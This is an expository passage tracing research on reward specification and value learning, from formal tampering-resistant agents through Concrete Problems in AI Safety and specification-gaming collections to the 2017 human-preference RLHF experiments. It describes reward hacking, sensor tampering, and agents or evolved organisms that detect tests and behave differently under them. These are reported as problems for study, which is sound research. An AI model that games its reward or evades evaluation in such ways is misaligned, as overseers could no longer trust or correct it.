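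In a small simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, an ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported the highest reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor. The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer interactions for later work. The constraint removes the incentive to tamper but does not make tampering impossible. For example, fixing the sensor at 0 in the neutral position satisfies the constraint, because both utility functions predict 0 there. Everitt and Hutter assumed that an agent would not tamper with its sensor by accident.

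The designer still has to choose the candidate utility functions and find initial probabilities for them that match the world model wherever the sensor is accurate. One way to find these probabilities is to work backwards from the rewards the agent expects in a few situations where the sensor is known to be accurate. Two such situations were enough in the simulation, but Everitt and Hutter left open how to do this reliably in general.

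### The hand-written learning rule

All of these agents have an explicit quantity to maximize, and they differ in which part people have to write:

| Design | What people write by hand |
|---|---|
| Hibbard's model-based agent | A utility function, in terms that match the agent's model of the world |
| Dewey's value learner | The pool of utility functions and the rule for what counts as evidence |
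| Armstrong's indifferent agent | The rule for which signals may change its utility function, and the compensation |
| Everitt and Hutter's constrained agent | The pool of utility functions, their initial probabilities and the consistency test |

Researchers have also continued to study hand-written utility functions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over histories, partly because a function that users can specify may be desirable for alignment. Whoever specifies such a function must decide what a history that ends early is worth, because some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, which can be interpreted as the agent's death. Ordinary AIXI in effect counts everything after that point as zero. This discourages risk when rewards are positive, but an agent with only negative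 rewards would do best to die as soon as possible.

Like Yudkowsky's procedure for extrapolating people's wishes, a learning rule can be much shorter than the values an agent learns with it. But a mistake in the rule is harder to correct by learning, because the agent uses the same rule to interpret the correction. If the agent wrongly treats a sarcastic "lovely, more tea" as approval, a second sarcastic remark will only make it more confident.

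Armstrong and colleagues concluded that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to steer the process in a direction it prefers. Preventing this requires working out a lot in advance, including, in their example, what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

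## The research agendas of 2015 and 2016

The formal models left designers to supply a pool of utility functions and a rule for weighing them against evidence, so machine-learning researchers had little to build or test. Between January 2015 and July 2016, three documents broke the question of what the utility function should be into smaller problems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a plan for training AI on learned rewards, lists all three among the work it builds on.

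### Learning from labelled outcomes

Soares (2015) suggested in *The Value Learning Problem* that a machine might learn what people value from outcomes they have labelled as good or bad. People can train a program to spot a cat in a video in a similar way, even though nobody can write an exact rule for doing so. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presented the paper as the last of six explaining the institute's research plans.

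Soares pictured a machine that builds a model of the world, predicts the outcome of each action, rates those outcomes and takes the action whose outcome is rated best. Labelled examples change how the machine rates outcomes. He rejected the simpler plan of training the machine with a reward signal because, like Dewey, he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to seize control of the signal.

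One difficulty is that the labels have to keep their meaning while the machine's model of the world changes. Suppose programmers want a machine to make diamond, in which each carbon atom is bonded to four others. They label examples by counting such atoms, and write a tool that finds atoms in the machine's model. The machine then discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but nothing listed as an atom. The tool finds no carbon, so every outcome scores zero under the new theory. If the machine still gives the old theory a one-in-a-million chance, it will act as if that theory were true, because only then do its actions affect the score.

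Soares called this problem ontology identification. He suggested that the machine could work out again what the labels refer to whenever its model improves, but thought this would take new ideas.

Labels can also leave out something too obvious to mention, such as the fact that puppets imitating happiness don't count as happy people. Yudkowsky had made this objection to Hibbard, but Soares turned it into the research task of designing a learner that notices what its examples leave unsettled and asks about it. The learner also has to ask the right questions. Otherwise it might ask about wind patterns and then elevation, and not ask whether people need brains until the programmers have lost interest.

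A machine that understood people well could guess which question matters. Soares therefore considered a "do what I mean" design, which infers preferences from a model of the machine's operator. Inverse reinforcement learning is one version, but he objected that existing forms described preferences in terms of what people observe. Suppose an operator asks a machine to hide a friend who is in danger. The machine could abandon the friend, spend the savings on the operator and report that the friend is safe. An operator who believed the report might prefer this to an honest rescue, but most people who knew the facts would not.

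Soares kept the older picture's superintelligent maximizer but dropped the hand-written ratings. His evidence is mostly thought experiments. The main laboratory result he cites is from 2002, when an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The result shows that a search can exploit parts of the world its designers left out of their model, but it doesn't involve learning values. Soares also thought that tests would never be enough, because a machine that knew its operators disapproved of its goals might behave well until it had passed them.

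### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Paul Christiano, who had tried in 2012 to define what a person would want after unlimited thought, also argued for a more modest target. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, he described two extremes. An ambitious learner knows people's long-term preferences so well that if humanity disappeared tomorrow, it could rebuild the civilization they would have wanted. A narrow learner knows that its user wants to get an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without causing new ones. It may correct mistakes that the user would recognize as mistakes, but it doesn't pursue short-term goals very different from the user's own.

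A narrow learner has an easier task because it can book the appointment without knowing which creatures matter morally or how large a future population should be. An ambitious learner needs answers to such questions, and Christiano doubted that people have a single consistent set of wants to find. In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, one reader added that different life experiences would give the same person different values. Another participant replied that anyone who believes this has good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed.

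Christiano also gave the main objection to the narrow approach. A very capable machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use those plans. Helping with appointments and bugs doesn't obviously lead to a machine that can make such plans for them.

Christiano answered that narrow learning may go further than it seems to. People have some clear intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and staying in control of their AI systems, and a machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue these while leaving people to decide what the resources are for. It could also help people avoid errors as they think about their values, and people with good assistants could carry out sophisticated plans of their own. He admitted that the machine would still need a robust concept of "meaningful control". This brings back part of the original difficulty, since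 the machine would be optimizing hard for something it had learned from examples, but a single concept is much less to learn than everything people value.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known agenda of the period, set out five problems that its six authors, including Christiano, considered ready for experiments. Three of the authors worked at Google Brain, one at OpenAI, and the other two at Stanford and Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute supported Christiano's part of the work with a grant and published an interview about the paper in 2016.

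Two of the six had already questioned MIRI's approach in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published. Jacob Steinhardt was not convinced that developers had to design AI for safety from the ground up. Dario Amodei doubted that using perception software nobody fully understood would necessarily make an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that he would accept many such parts in a safe design, but he didn't expect anyone to make a finished system safe by adding to it.

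In the interview, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, Amodei explained why he wrote the paper. He had worked on speech recognizers that were nearly as good as people on clear, unaccented American speech but failed on accents and background noise. At Google, he had seen photo software label people of colour as gorillas. He found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work thought-provoking, but wanted to study systems that people were already building or would build within a few years. Chris Olah made a similar point in Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016). He called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the five problems as minor for current systems but important for future ones.

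The paper illustrates the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

| Source of the trouble | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Close its eyes, if its reward is for seeing no mess |
| The objective is too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
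| The robot is still learning | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| The robot is still learning | Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office |

A designer could penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but can't list everything else it might break. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing all change instead. A robot penalized for any change from the room's starting state would also stop people from changing anything. The penalty could instead be based on how the room would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The robot might also learn the penalty from many tasks, since painting robots and cleaning robots should both avoid knocking over furniture.

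Reward hacking can happen for several reasons. The robot sees only part of the office, so any reward based on what it sees gives it a reason to look away. A measure can also stop working once something optimizes for it. Cleaning an office well may normally take more bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain. Learning the reward does not remove the problem, because a neural network that judges cleanliness may give absurdly high scores to some unusual inputs, and the robot has an incentive to find them.

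Each suggested remedy covers only some of these cases. Capping the reward discourages extreme plans but doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes. Designers could combine several rewards, though one trick might work on all of them. A second AI system could search for situations that the robot rates highly and people rate poorly, but it would have to be more powerful than the robot in the relevant way. Designers could also train the reward function in advance and then leave it unchanged, which stops the robot from influencing it but also stops people from improving it. Hibbard had faced the same choice when he replaced his fixed happiness recognizer with one that kept learning.

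For objectives that take a lot of work to check, Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time but has to do well all of the time. If a thorough inspection of an office takes two hours and the robot needs 1,000 practice sessions, inspecting after every session would take 2,000 hours, while inspecting after 50 would take 100. From those 50 inspections, the robot might learn that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the result, and then that visible dirt predicts it with even less effort. Hiding dirt under a rug would make these easier signals misleading without improving the real reward, provided that an inspection would find the dirt.

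*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested first testing agents on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and showing them their reward in a random 10% of attempts. In a harder version, an agent would learn Atari games by asking for the score at a few well-chosen moments.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* keeps the assumption that a correct objective exists and that the system should maximize it. It drops superintelligence as the starting point and does not require a machine to learn human values as a whole. For evidence, it reviews earlier research and known cases, such as game-playing agents that exploit bugs to win. It proposes experiments but reports no results. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real-world cases to look for aspects that such frameworks miss.

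### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

Deep learning's successes also changed MIRI's plans. In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that half its research team would spend at least a year on the possibility that techniques like those already in use would lead to general AI. It explained that fairly simple methods based on neural networks were proving powerful and general, and it hoped the work would make it easier to collaborate with other AI researchers. The new programme concentrated on "task AI", which carries out limited instructions, instead of AI that tries to improve the whole world over the long term. Like Christiano's narrow learning, this was a more modest goal, but it limited what the machine does rather than what it has to know about people.

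Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) published the agenda itself, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in July. They cited recent AI successes at Atari games, Go and image captioning, and credited Christiano with many of the initial ideas. They thought writing a complete objective by hand looked "impossibly difficult", for reasons that also made it hard to specify a correct process for learning one. Some of their eight topics are therefore about getting the objective right, and others about limiting the damage if it is wrong.

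According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), four of the topics roughly match problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*: noticing ambiguous cases, helping people judge a system's work, limiting side effects, and setting goals about the world instead of about sensor readings. The other four are imitating people reliably, learning cautious concepts, not optimizing too hard, and removing incentives to deceive people or compete for resources.

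For Soares's problem of ambiguous labels, Taylor and colleagues pointed to an existing method called "Knows What It Knows" learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits its examples, and classifies a new case only if those hypotheses all give the same answer. In the story of the tank photographs, it would keep both "tank" and "cloudy day", and would ask about a tank in sunshine because the two give different answers. Efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the method requires one of the hypotheses to be correct. Taylor and colleagues also reported a better-sourced case than the tank story. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them that a classifier in his laboratory had learned to identify bugs by the size of the bubbles in their microscope slides, which varied with the day each slide was made.

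Taylor and colleagues gave the example of a machine whose goal is to put a sandwich in a room. It could instead show the camera a printed picture, put a rock of the right weight on the scales and trick the person who presses the reward button. They suggested having the machine summarize each state of the world by what it could observe later, and seek states whose summaries resemble that of a room known to contain a sandwich. The picture would then fail, because moving the camera would reveal it. But a machine that plugged itself into a virtual reality could see a convincing sandwich from every angle, so they also suggested allowing the summary to change only slowly. Just before it enters the virtual reality, the machine can still find out that there is no sandwich, so its summary is far from the right one and can't reach it in one step. They had not formalized or tested this idea.

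Of the topics, mild optimization, which means not optimizing too hard, departs furthest from the older picture. Bostrom had suggested a machine that accepts any good-enough plan, but the first such plan it finds might be extreme. Taylor's alternative, quantilization, picks at random from, say, the 1% of actions most likely to succeed. Suppose one in a million of all the available actions would be disastrous. Choosing from only 1% of them makes any single action at most 100 times as likely to be picked, so the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000. A maximizer has no such limit, because the disastrous action may be the one that scores best. The hard part is finding a set of actions that is safe to choose from at random but whose best 1% can still accomplish the task.

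Taylor and colleagues kept MIRI's focus on machines far more capable than current ones, and wanted guarantees that a system would eventually make no significant mistakes. They dropped the idea that a well-chosen objective would be enough. Like the other two documents, theirs reports no new experiments and draws its evidence from what existing methods could and couldn't do. They also warned that an uncertain machine, such as the robot in cooperative IRL, would stop being cautious if it became confident of something false. A machine that became sure people value only the feeling of pleasure might gather resources to give opiates to as many people as possible.

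## The boat race and the lists of reward functions gone wrong

In December 2016, Dario Amodei, who had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and his OpenAI colleague Jack Clark published what became a classic example of reward hacking.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives players points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

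OpenAI used this score as the reward. It had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. This was a natural assumption because a boat that follows the route passes the targets on the way.

The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course. As a hypothetical example, if a race took a minute and passed 30 targets, and each lap of the lagoon took five seconds and hit three, a minute of circling would hit 36.

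OpenAI used the game's score as the reward instead of writing its own description of a good race. The game's designers had written that score for people, who already know that the aim of a race is to finish. A reward for crossing the finish line would have been easy to write, but an untrained agent might drive around for a very long time before earning it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off. Rewards for intermediate steps are easier to learn from but may distort the goal, while a reward only for completing the task may be accurate but too rare to learn from.

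Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could rate its attempts, and a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could learn from many similar games that the goal of a race is usually to finish. They tested none of these remedies on the boat, and they warned that the third could go wrong too. An agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as a minor mistake even where the stakes are higher.

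### Three collections

Other researchers had been telling similar stories for decades, mostly in conversation. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected them from people who work with evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm makes many varied copies of a program or design, scores each with a fitness function, which is in effect a hand-written objective, and breeds the next generation from the best. The organizers sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" collection, with the submitters as co-authors. Some of the 32 are valid solutions that nobody had expected, rather than failures. For example, a six-legged robot walked without putting a foot on the ground by flipping over and using its elbows.

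Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a list of specification gaming in April 2018 with 30 examples, most of them from other people's lists. Anyone could submit more through an online form, and Krakovna checked that each was a clear case of gaming rather than merely a poor or surprising solution. By April 2020, when Krakovna and colleagues discussed it in a DeepMind article, the list had about 60 examples. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet with entries up to 2021, has 62. A later unofficial copy, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69, including several about language models.

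At least 14 of the 62 entries come from Lehman and colleagues, so the two lists are not independent evidence. A single project can also account for several entries. Karl Sims's simulated creatures of 1994, for example, appear three times.

### Three kinds of mistake

Peter Krcah wanted to breed simulated creatures that could jump. As Lehman and colleagues recount, he first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced some real jumpers, about 15 cm tall, that cleared 7 cm, but it also produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored creatures by the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures scored nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw that each had a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air. Both measures are sensible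 for an animal of ordinary shape, but creatures with other shapes could score well on them without jumping.

In Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment, the goal was reasonable but the simulator had a flaw. Feldt was evolving a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller varies the pressure on the drums. Controllers scored well if they kept the forces on the aircraft, cable and pilot low. Feldt expected slow progress, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They were braking so violently that the force became too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, like a car's mileage counter passing its last digit, and the simulator recorded a landing with no force.

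The third kind of mistake comes from reward shaping, or adding rewards for steps towards a goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the target. Suppose each metre of approach earns 1 point, and a loop takes the bicycle from 10 metres away to 8 and back again. Every lap earns 2 points, and the agent can ride for ever. If each metre of retreat also loses 1 point, the lap earns 2 − 2 = 0. Krakovna and colleagues state the general rule that shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". Potential-based shaping gives each situation a value and rewards only the change in that value, so any route back to the start earns nothing overall, leaving discounting aside. They also count the boat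 race as a shaping failure, although in OpenAI's account the score came only from the targets, with no reward for finishing.

### Failures without a denominator

These cases show that an objective can look right to competent people and still reward something they don't want, and that people easily miss the problem. Krcah's numbers looked like a breakthrough until he watched the creatures. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias, since the person who left a loophole open didn't notice it, however obvious it seems in print.

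The collections can't show how often this happens. People sent in stories because something had gone wrong in an interesting way, and nobody counted the reward functions that worked. The failure rate would be 6.2% if the 62 entries came from 1,000 projects, but about 0.06% if they came from 100,000. But researchers usually fix a bug without publishing it, so the lists may contain only a small fraction of the failures. Lehman and colleagues haven't measured the rate, but their informed opinion is that a gap between what people meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common surprise in their field.

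A better way to estimate how often reward functions go wrong is to examine ones that weren't selected because they failed. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They devised eight simple checks, applied them to reward functions from earlier research, and found flaws in nearly all of them. Compared with the lists of failures, this is much stronger evidence that hand-written rewards are usually imperfect. However, a flawed reward function doesn't always produce bad driving, because a learning algorithm may never find the flaw.

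*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined what trained policies did. One of its tests used a benchmark for simulated humanoid robots, which comes with hand-written rewards for tasks such as walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed frantically. To check that the training method was not to blame, the researchers wrote two simple policies themselves, which earned similar rewards by hopping backwards and by rocking on the spot. Both raters were researchers on the study, and the result covers only a few tasks, but unlike a list of failures, the study measured how often a high reward was misleading.

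### Written and learned objectives

By 2018 researchers were citing these failures as a reason to learn objectives from people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* mentions the boat and Lehman's collection as examples of results to avoid, and proposes learning the reward from a user's feedback. In a set of slides titled *Scalable agent alignment*, Leike (2019) put the circling boat next to move 37, which astonished Go experts and helped DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. In both cases an algorithm found something its designers had not thought of. The difference is whether people wanted it, and the argument was that a machine has to learn this from people.

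The lists support only part of that argument. In seven of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the reward came from a learned model or from human judgement. In one, a robot arm had to push an object onto a red marker. Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish pictures of the finished task from pictures of the unfinished one, and rewarded the arm according to the classifier's confidence. The arm moved in a peculiar way that was missing from the classifier's examples of failure, and the classifier gave a 1.0 probability of success while the object was still in the wrong place. Four more entries concern learned rewards in Atari games, including Pong, and another concerns a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The seventh is a weaker example because the fault was a coding error, which reversed the sign of a learned reward for text, so the model learned to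 write what people had rated worst.

Seven entries out of 62 is weak evidence that learned rewards fail less often, because the same selection problem applies. All seven date from 2017 or later, while the other entries go back to 1983, when hardly anyone trained agents on learned rewards. The proportion therefore reflects what researchers were building as much as what tends to fail. Two further entries concern a learned model of the environment. In one, an agent practising inside a neural network's imitation of a shooting game discovered movements that made the monsters' fireballs vanish. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had predicted the same weakness in learned rewards.

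Human judges also miss things. In another test in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters judged from videos whether a robot had completed its task. Their ratings agreed well with the benchmark's scores for table-top jobs such as pressing a button, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.36 for patient-care tasks. The researchers suspect that this is because patient care depends so much on things a video doesn't show, such as how hard the robot is pressing. One policy that scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch pressed on the arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A line of code that reads the force sensor would catch this, but a reward learned from people who watch such videos could easily miss it.

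The three kinds of mistake also differ in how much learning from people would help. Someone comparing videos of Krcah's creatures would see at once which ones were jumping, but a person who saw only the readings from Feldt's simulator would have approved of the landings. The mathematical rule solves the bicycle problem without human judgement.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled that Amodei had loved the boat because "It explains the safety problem." Clark saw no difference between the boat and a language model trained on a confusing reward that only correlates with being helpful. This is an analogy from a speech, not a finding, but it applies the boat's lesson to any imperfect reward, however it was produced.

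### The case for better engineering

Many of the failures had simple fixes. Sims's first walking creatures grew tall and fell over, because falling counted as speed, so he let them settle before measuring. Neural networks meant to learn which foods were poisonous had learned only that food and poison alternated, so the researchers shuffled the order. Someone could reasonably conclude that hand-written objectives need debugging, like any other code, not replacing.

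Some of the repairs failed, though, including Krcah's second measure. William Punch and a group of physicists used an algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected their model, but the next result broke a different law of physics, and they gave up the collaboration. Charles Ofria needed three attempts to remove digital organisms that had evolved to reproduce faster. He first tested each mutant separately, but the organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop reproducing during it. He then made the test conditions match normal ones, and the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some slipped through.

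Debugging a reward also has a mathematical limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a stand-in reward unhackable if switching to a policy that earns more of it never reduces the true reward. When an agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, this is possible only if the two rewards rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant, and so useless as a guide. Otherwise, an agent that can mix behaviours in any proportion can nearly always give up a little of the true reward for more of the stand-in. Useful unhackable rewards do exist when the agent has only a limited set of policies to choose from. The theorem applies equally to hand-written and learned rewards.

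Krakovna noticed that people shown a single example often reply that the designer could just close the loophole, and that they find this reply less convincing after seeing 50. How people found the loopholes matters more than how many there were. In each repaired case, someone looked at the behaviour, recognized that it was wrong and could start again because the failure had done harm only in a simulation. Debugging offers much less protection when the first serious failure does real harm, when the system behaves differently under test, or when nobody can tell good results from bad ones by looking.

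Debugging a reward also resembles learning one. Abbeel and Ng had noted that engineers adjust rewards by hand until the robot behaves as they want, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes much the same routine. The final formula is hand-written, but many of its terms are there because someone disliked what they saw the agent do. Each round takes a full training run and an expert who can turn that dislike into code. Asking people for their judgements directly, while the agent is still learning, would remove the need to write those judgements as code.

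## The 2017 experiment in learning rewards from human comparisons

People can often recognize behaviour they want without being able to write it as a formula or perform it themselves. Nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, for example, so inverse reinforcement learning has no demonstration to work from. Someone could instead score everything the robot does, but training a neural network by reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and that person would have to watch all of it.

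In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used much less of people's time by training a second neural network to predict which of two short clips a person would prefer, then using its predictions as the reward. Researchers now call such a network a reward model, and the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The six authors, most of whom worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, included Dario Amodei and Shane Legg.

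### Earlier ways of learning from judgements

Others had already trained agents on human judgements. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) described TAMER, a system in which a trainer watches an agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER learns to predict these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it doesn't add up future approval, because a trainer who understands the task already considers an action's later effects when judging it.

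Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines on average. The other methods compared learned without a trainer and had cleared about five lines at most by then. The best of these methods reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. At least a quarter of the trainers couldn't program. But the trainer had to watch the agent as it played, which is practical only if the agent learns quickly.

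Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, asked for rankings instead of approval. They were thinking of robot swarms, where an expert may be unable to write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do, but can still tell a good performance from a bad one. The expert compares each new performance as a whole with the best one so far. They tested this on two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing doses of a cancer drug, with a program standing in for the expert. In the cancer problem, the program preferred whichever treatment ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. About 15 comparisons were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning, which was given an expert demonstration.

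Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced whole performances with pairs of short snippets that began from the same situation. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the snippet closer to it. On their version of the hill problem, where a program again answered the questions, it took more than 500 random questions to do as well as 50 carefully chosen ones.

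### From clips to a reward

The 2017 method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software picks pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
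3. A training algorithm fits the reward model to the answers.

As the policy improves, the person sees new kinds of behaviour, and their answers update the reward that the policy is learning from. The reward model learns the objective from people's comparisons, and the reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize the predicted reward.

Nobody ever gives the system a number. The reward model assigns a reward to every time step, and the software adds these up over each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

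e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for working out scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.731. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Ziebart and colleagues had assumed the same noisy rationality in taxi drivers.

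The formula implies that people almost never make a mistake when one clip is much better. Christiano and colleagues thought this was unrealistic, because a person can press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. They therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the example, the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708.

| Difference between the totals | Bradley-Terry probability | With 10% random answers |
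|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.950 |

With a difference of 10, the plain formula gives a wrong answer a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake could force large changes in the reward model. With the allowance, the chance is about 1 in 20, so the answer can be explained as a mistake without changing the model much. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) had made the opposite assumption, that users may misjudge two performances of similar quality but never two that are far enough apart.

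Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it gave the first clip a probability of 0.708, the penalty is 0.35 if the person chose that clip and 1.23 if they chose the other. A single answer doesn't show which moment in the clip the person liked, but over hundreds of answers, a model gets the lowest total penalty by giving high rewards to the moments that the preferred clips have in common.

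To choose its questions, the software trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This was a rough way to estimate which answer would be most useful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to compare consistently. When a program supplied perfect answers on the robot tasks, a reward model also learned much better from comparisons than from exact scores, probably because the size of the scores varied so much. In the Atari games, neither kind of answer was consistently better.

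### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Most of the tests used tasks that already had a hand-written reward. Christiano and colleagues hid this reward from the agent and used it only to measure the results. To remove hints about the goal, they also blacked out the score on the Atari screens and let attempts continue after a robot fell over, because ending them could teach the agent that falling was bad.

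Contractors answered most of the questions after reading a one- or two-sentence description of each task. For comparison, the researchers ran the same method with a program that always chose the clip with the higher built-in reward, and also trained agents directly on the built-in reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as running and balancing a pole, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the built-in reward. Depending on the task, a human answer was 50% to 100% as useful as one from the program. With 1,400 answers from the program, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the built-in reward. The researchers suggested that the reward model made learning easier because it had learned to give credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward.

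The seven Atari games were harder, and people answered 5,500 questions for each. Agents improved substantially on most of the games, and on some they matched or beat agents trained on the score. The 5,500 human answers were often about as useful as 3,300 answers from the program. The researchers thought the human answers might have been less useful because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another or worked at uneven rates.

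The clearest failure was Qbert, a game about hopping between coloured blocks. With human feedback, the agent never learned to finish the first level, perhaps because clips of a second or two are hard to follow. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), was harsher, saying that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. The paper reports Breakout scores of 20 to 50, but the agent earned those after training on the program's answers rather than people's.

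People's feedback did better than the built-in reward in two cases. In the driving game Enduro, the score rewards passing other cars, which an agent rarely manages while driving at random. People preferred clips in which the agent made any progress towards passing, so it had something to learn from early on. It did better than the same algorithm trained on the score. On Ant, a four-legged robot task, human answers produced clearly better results than answers based on the built-in reward. Contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The built-in reward included a similar bonus, but it was less useful.

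In both cases, people were in effect shaping the reward, the practice that had made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle ride in circles. On Ant, though, the researchers had suggested the shaping themselves in their instructions. The evidence is also thin, because each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs.

The researchers then taught behaviours that had no built-in reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours in that time. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars instead of passing them,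 although changes in the background confused it.

The paper says it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for these behaviours, but OpenAI did write one for the backflip. Writing it took two hours, longer than teaching the backflip through feedback. The reward was a short formula that multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor based on the robot's height and movement. The robot trained on it did flip, but OpenAI thought it looked much less elegant than the one trained on feedback. This comparison covers only one behaviour, and the researchers gave the feedback and judged the elegance themselves.

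### Endless rallies and a false grasp

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. One version collected all its comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so its rallies were very long.

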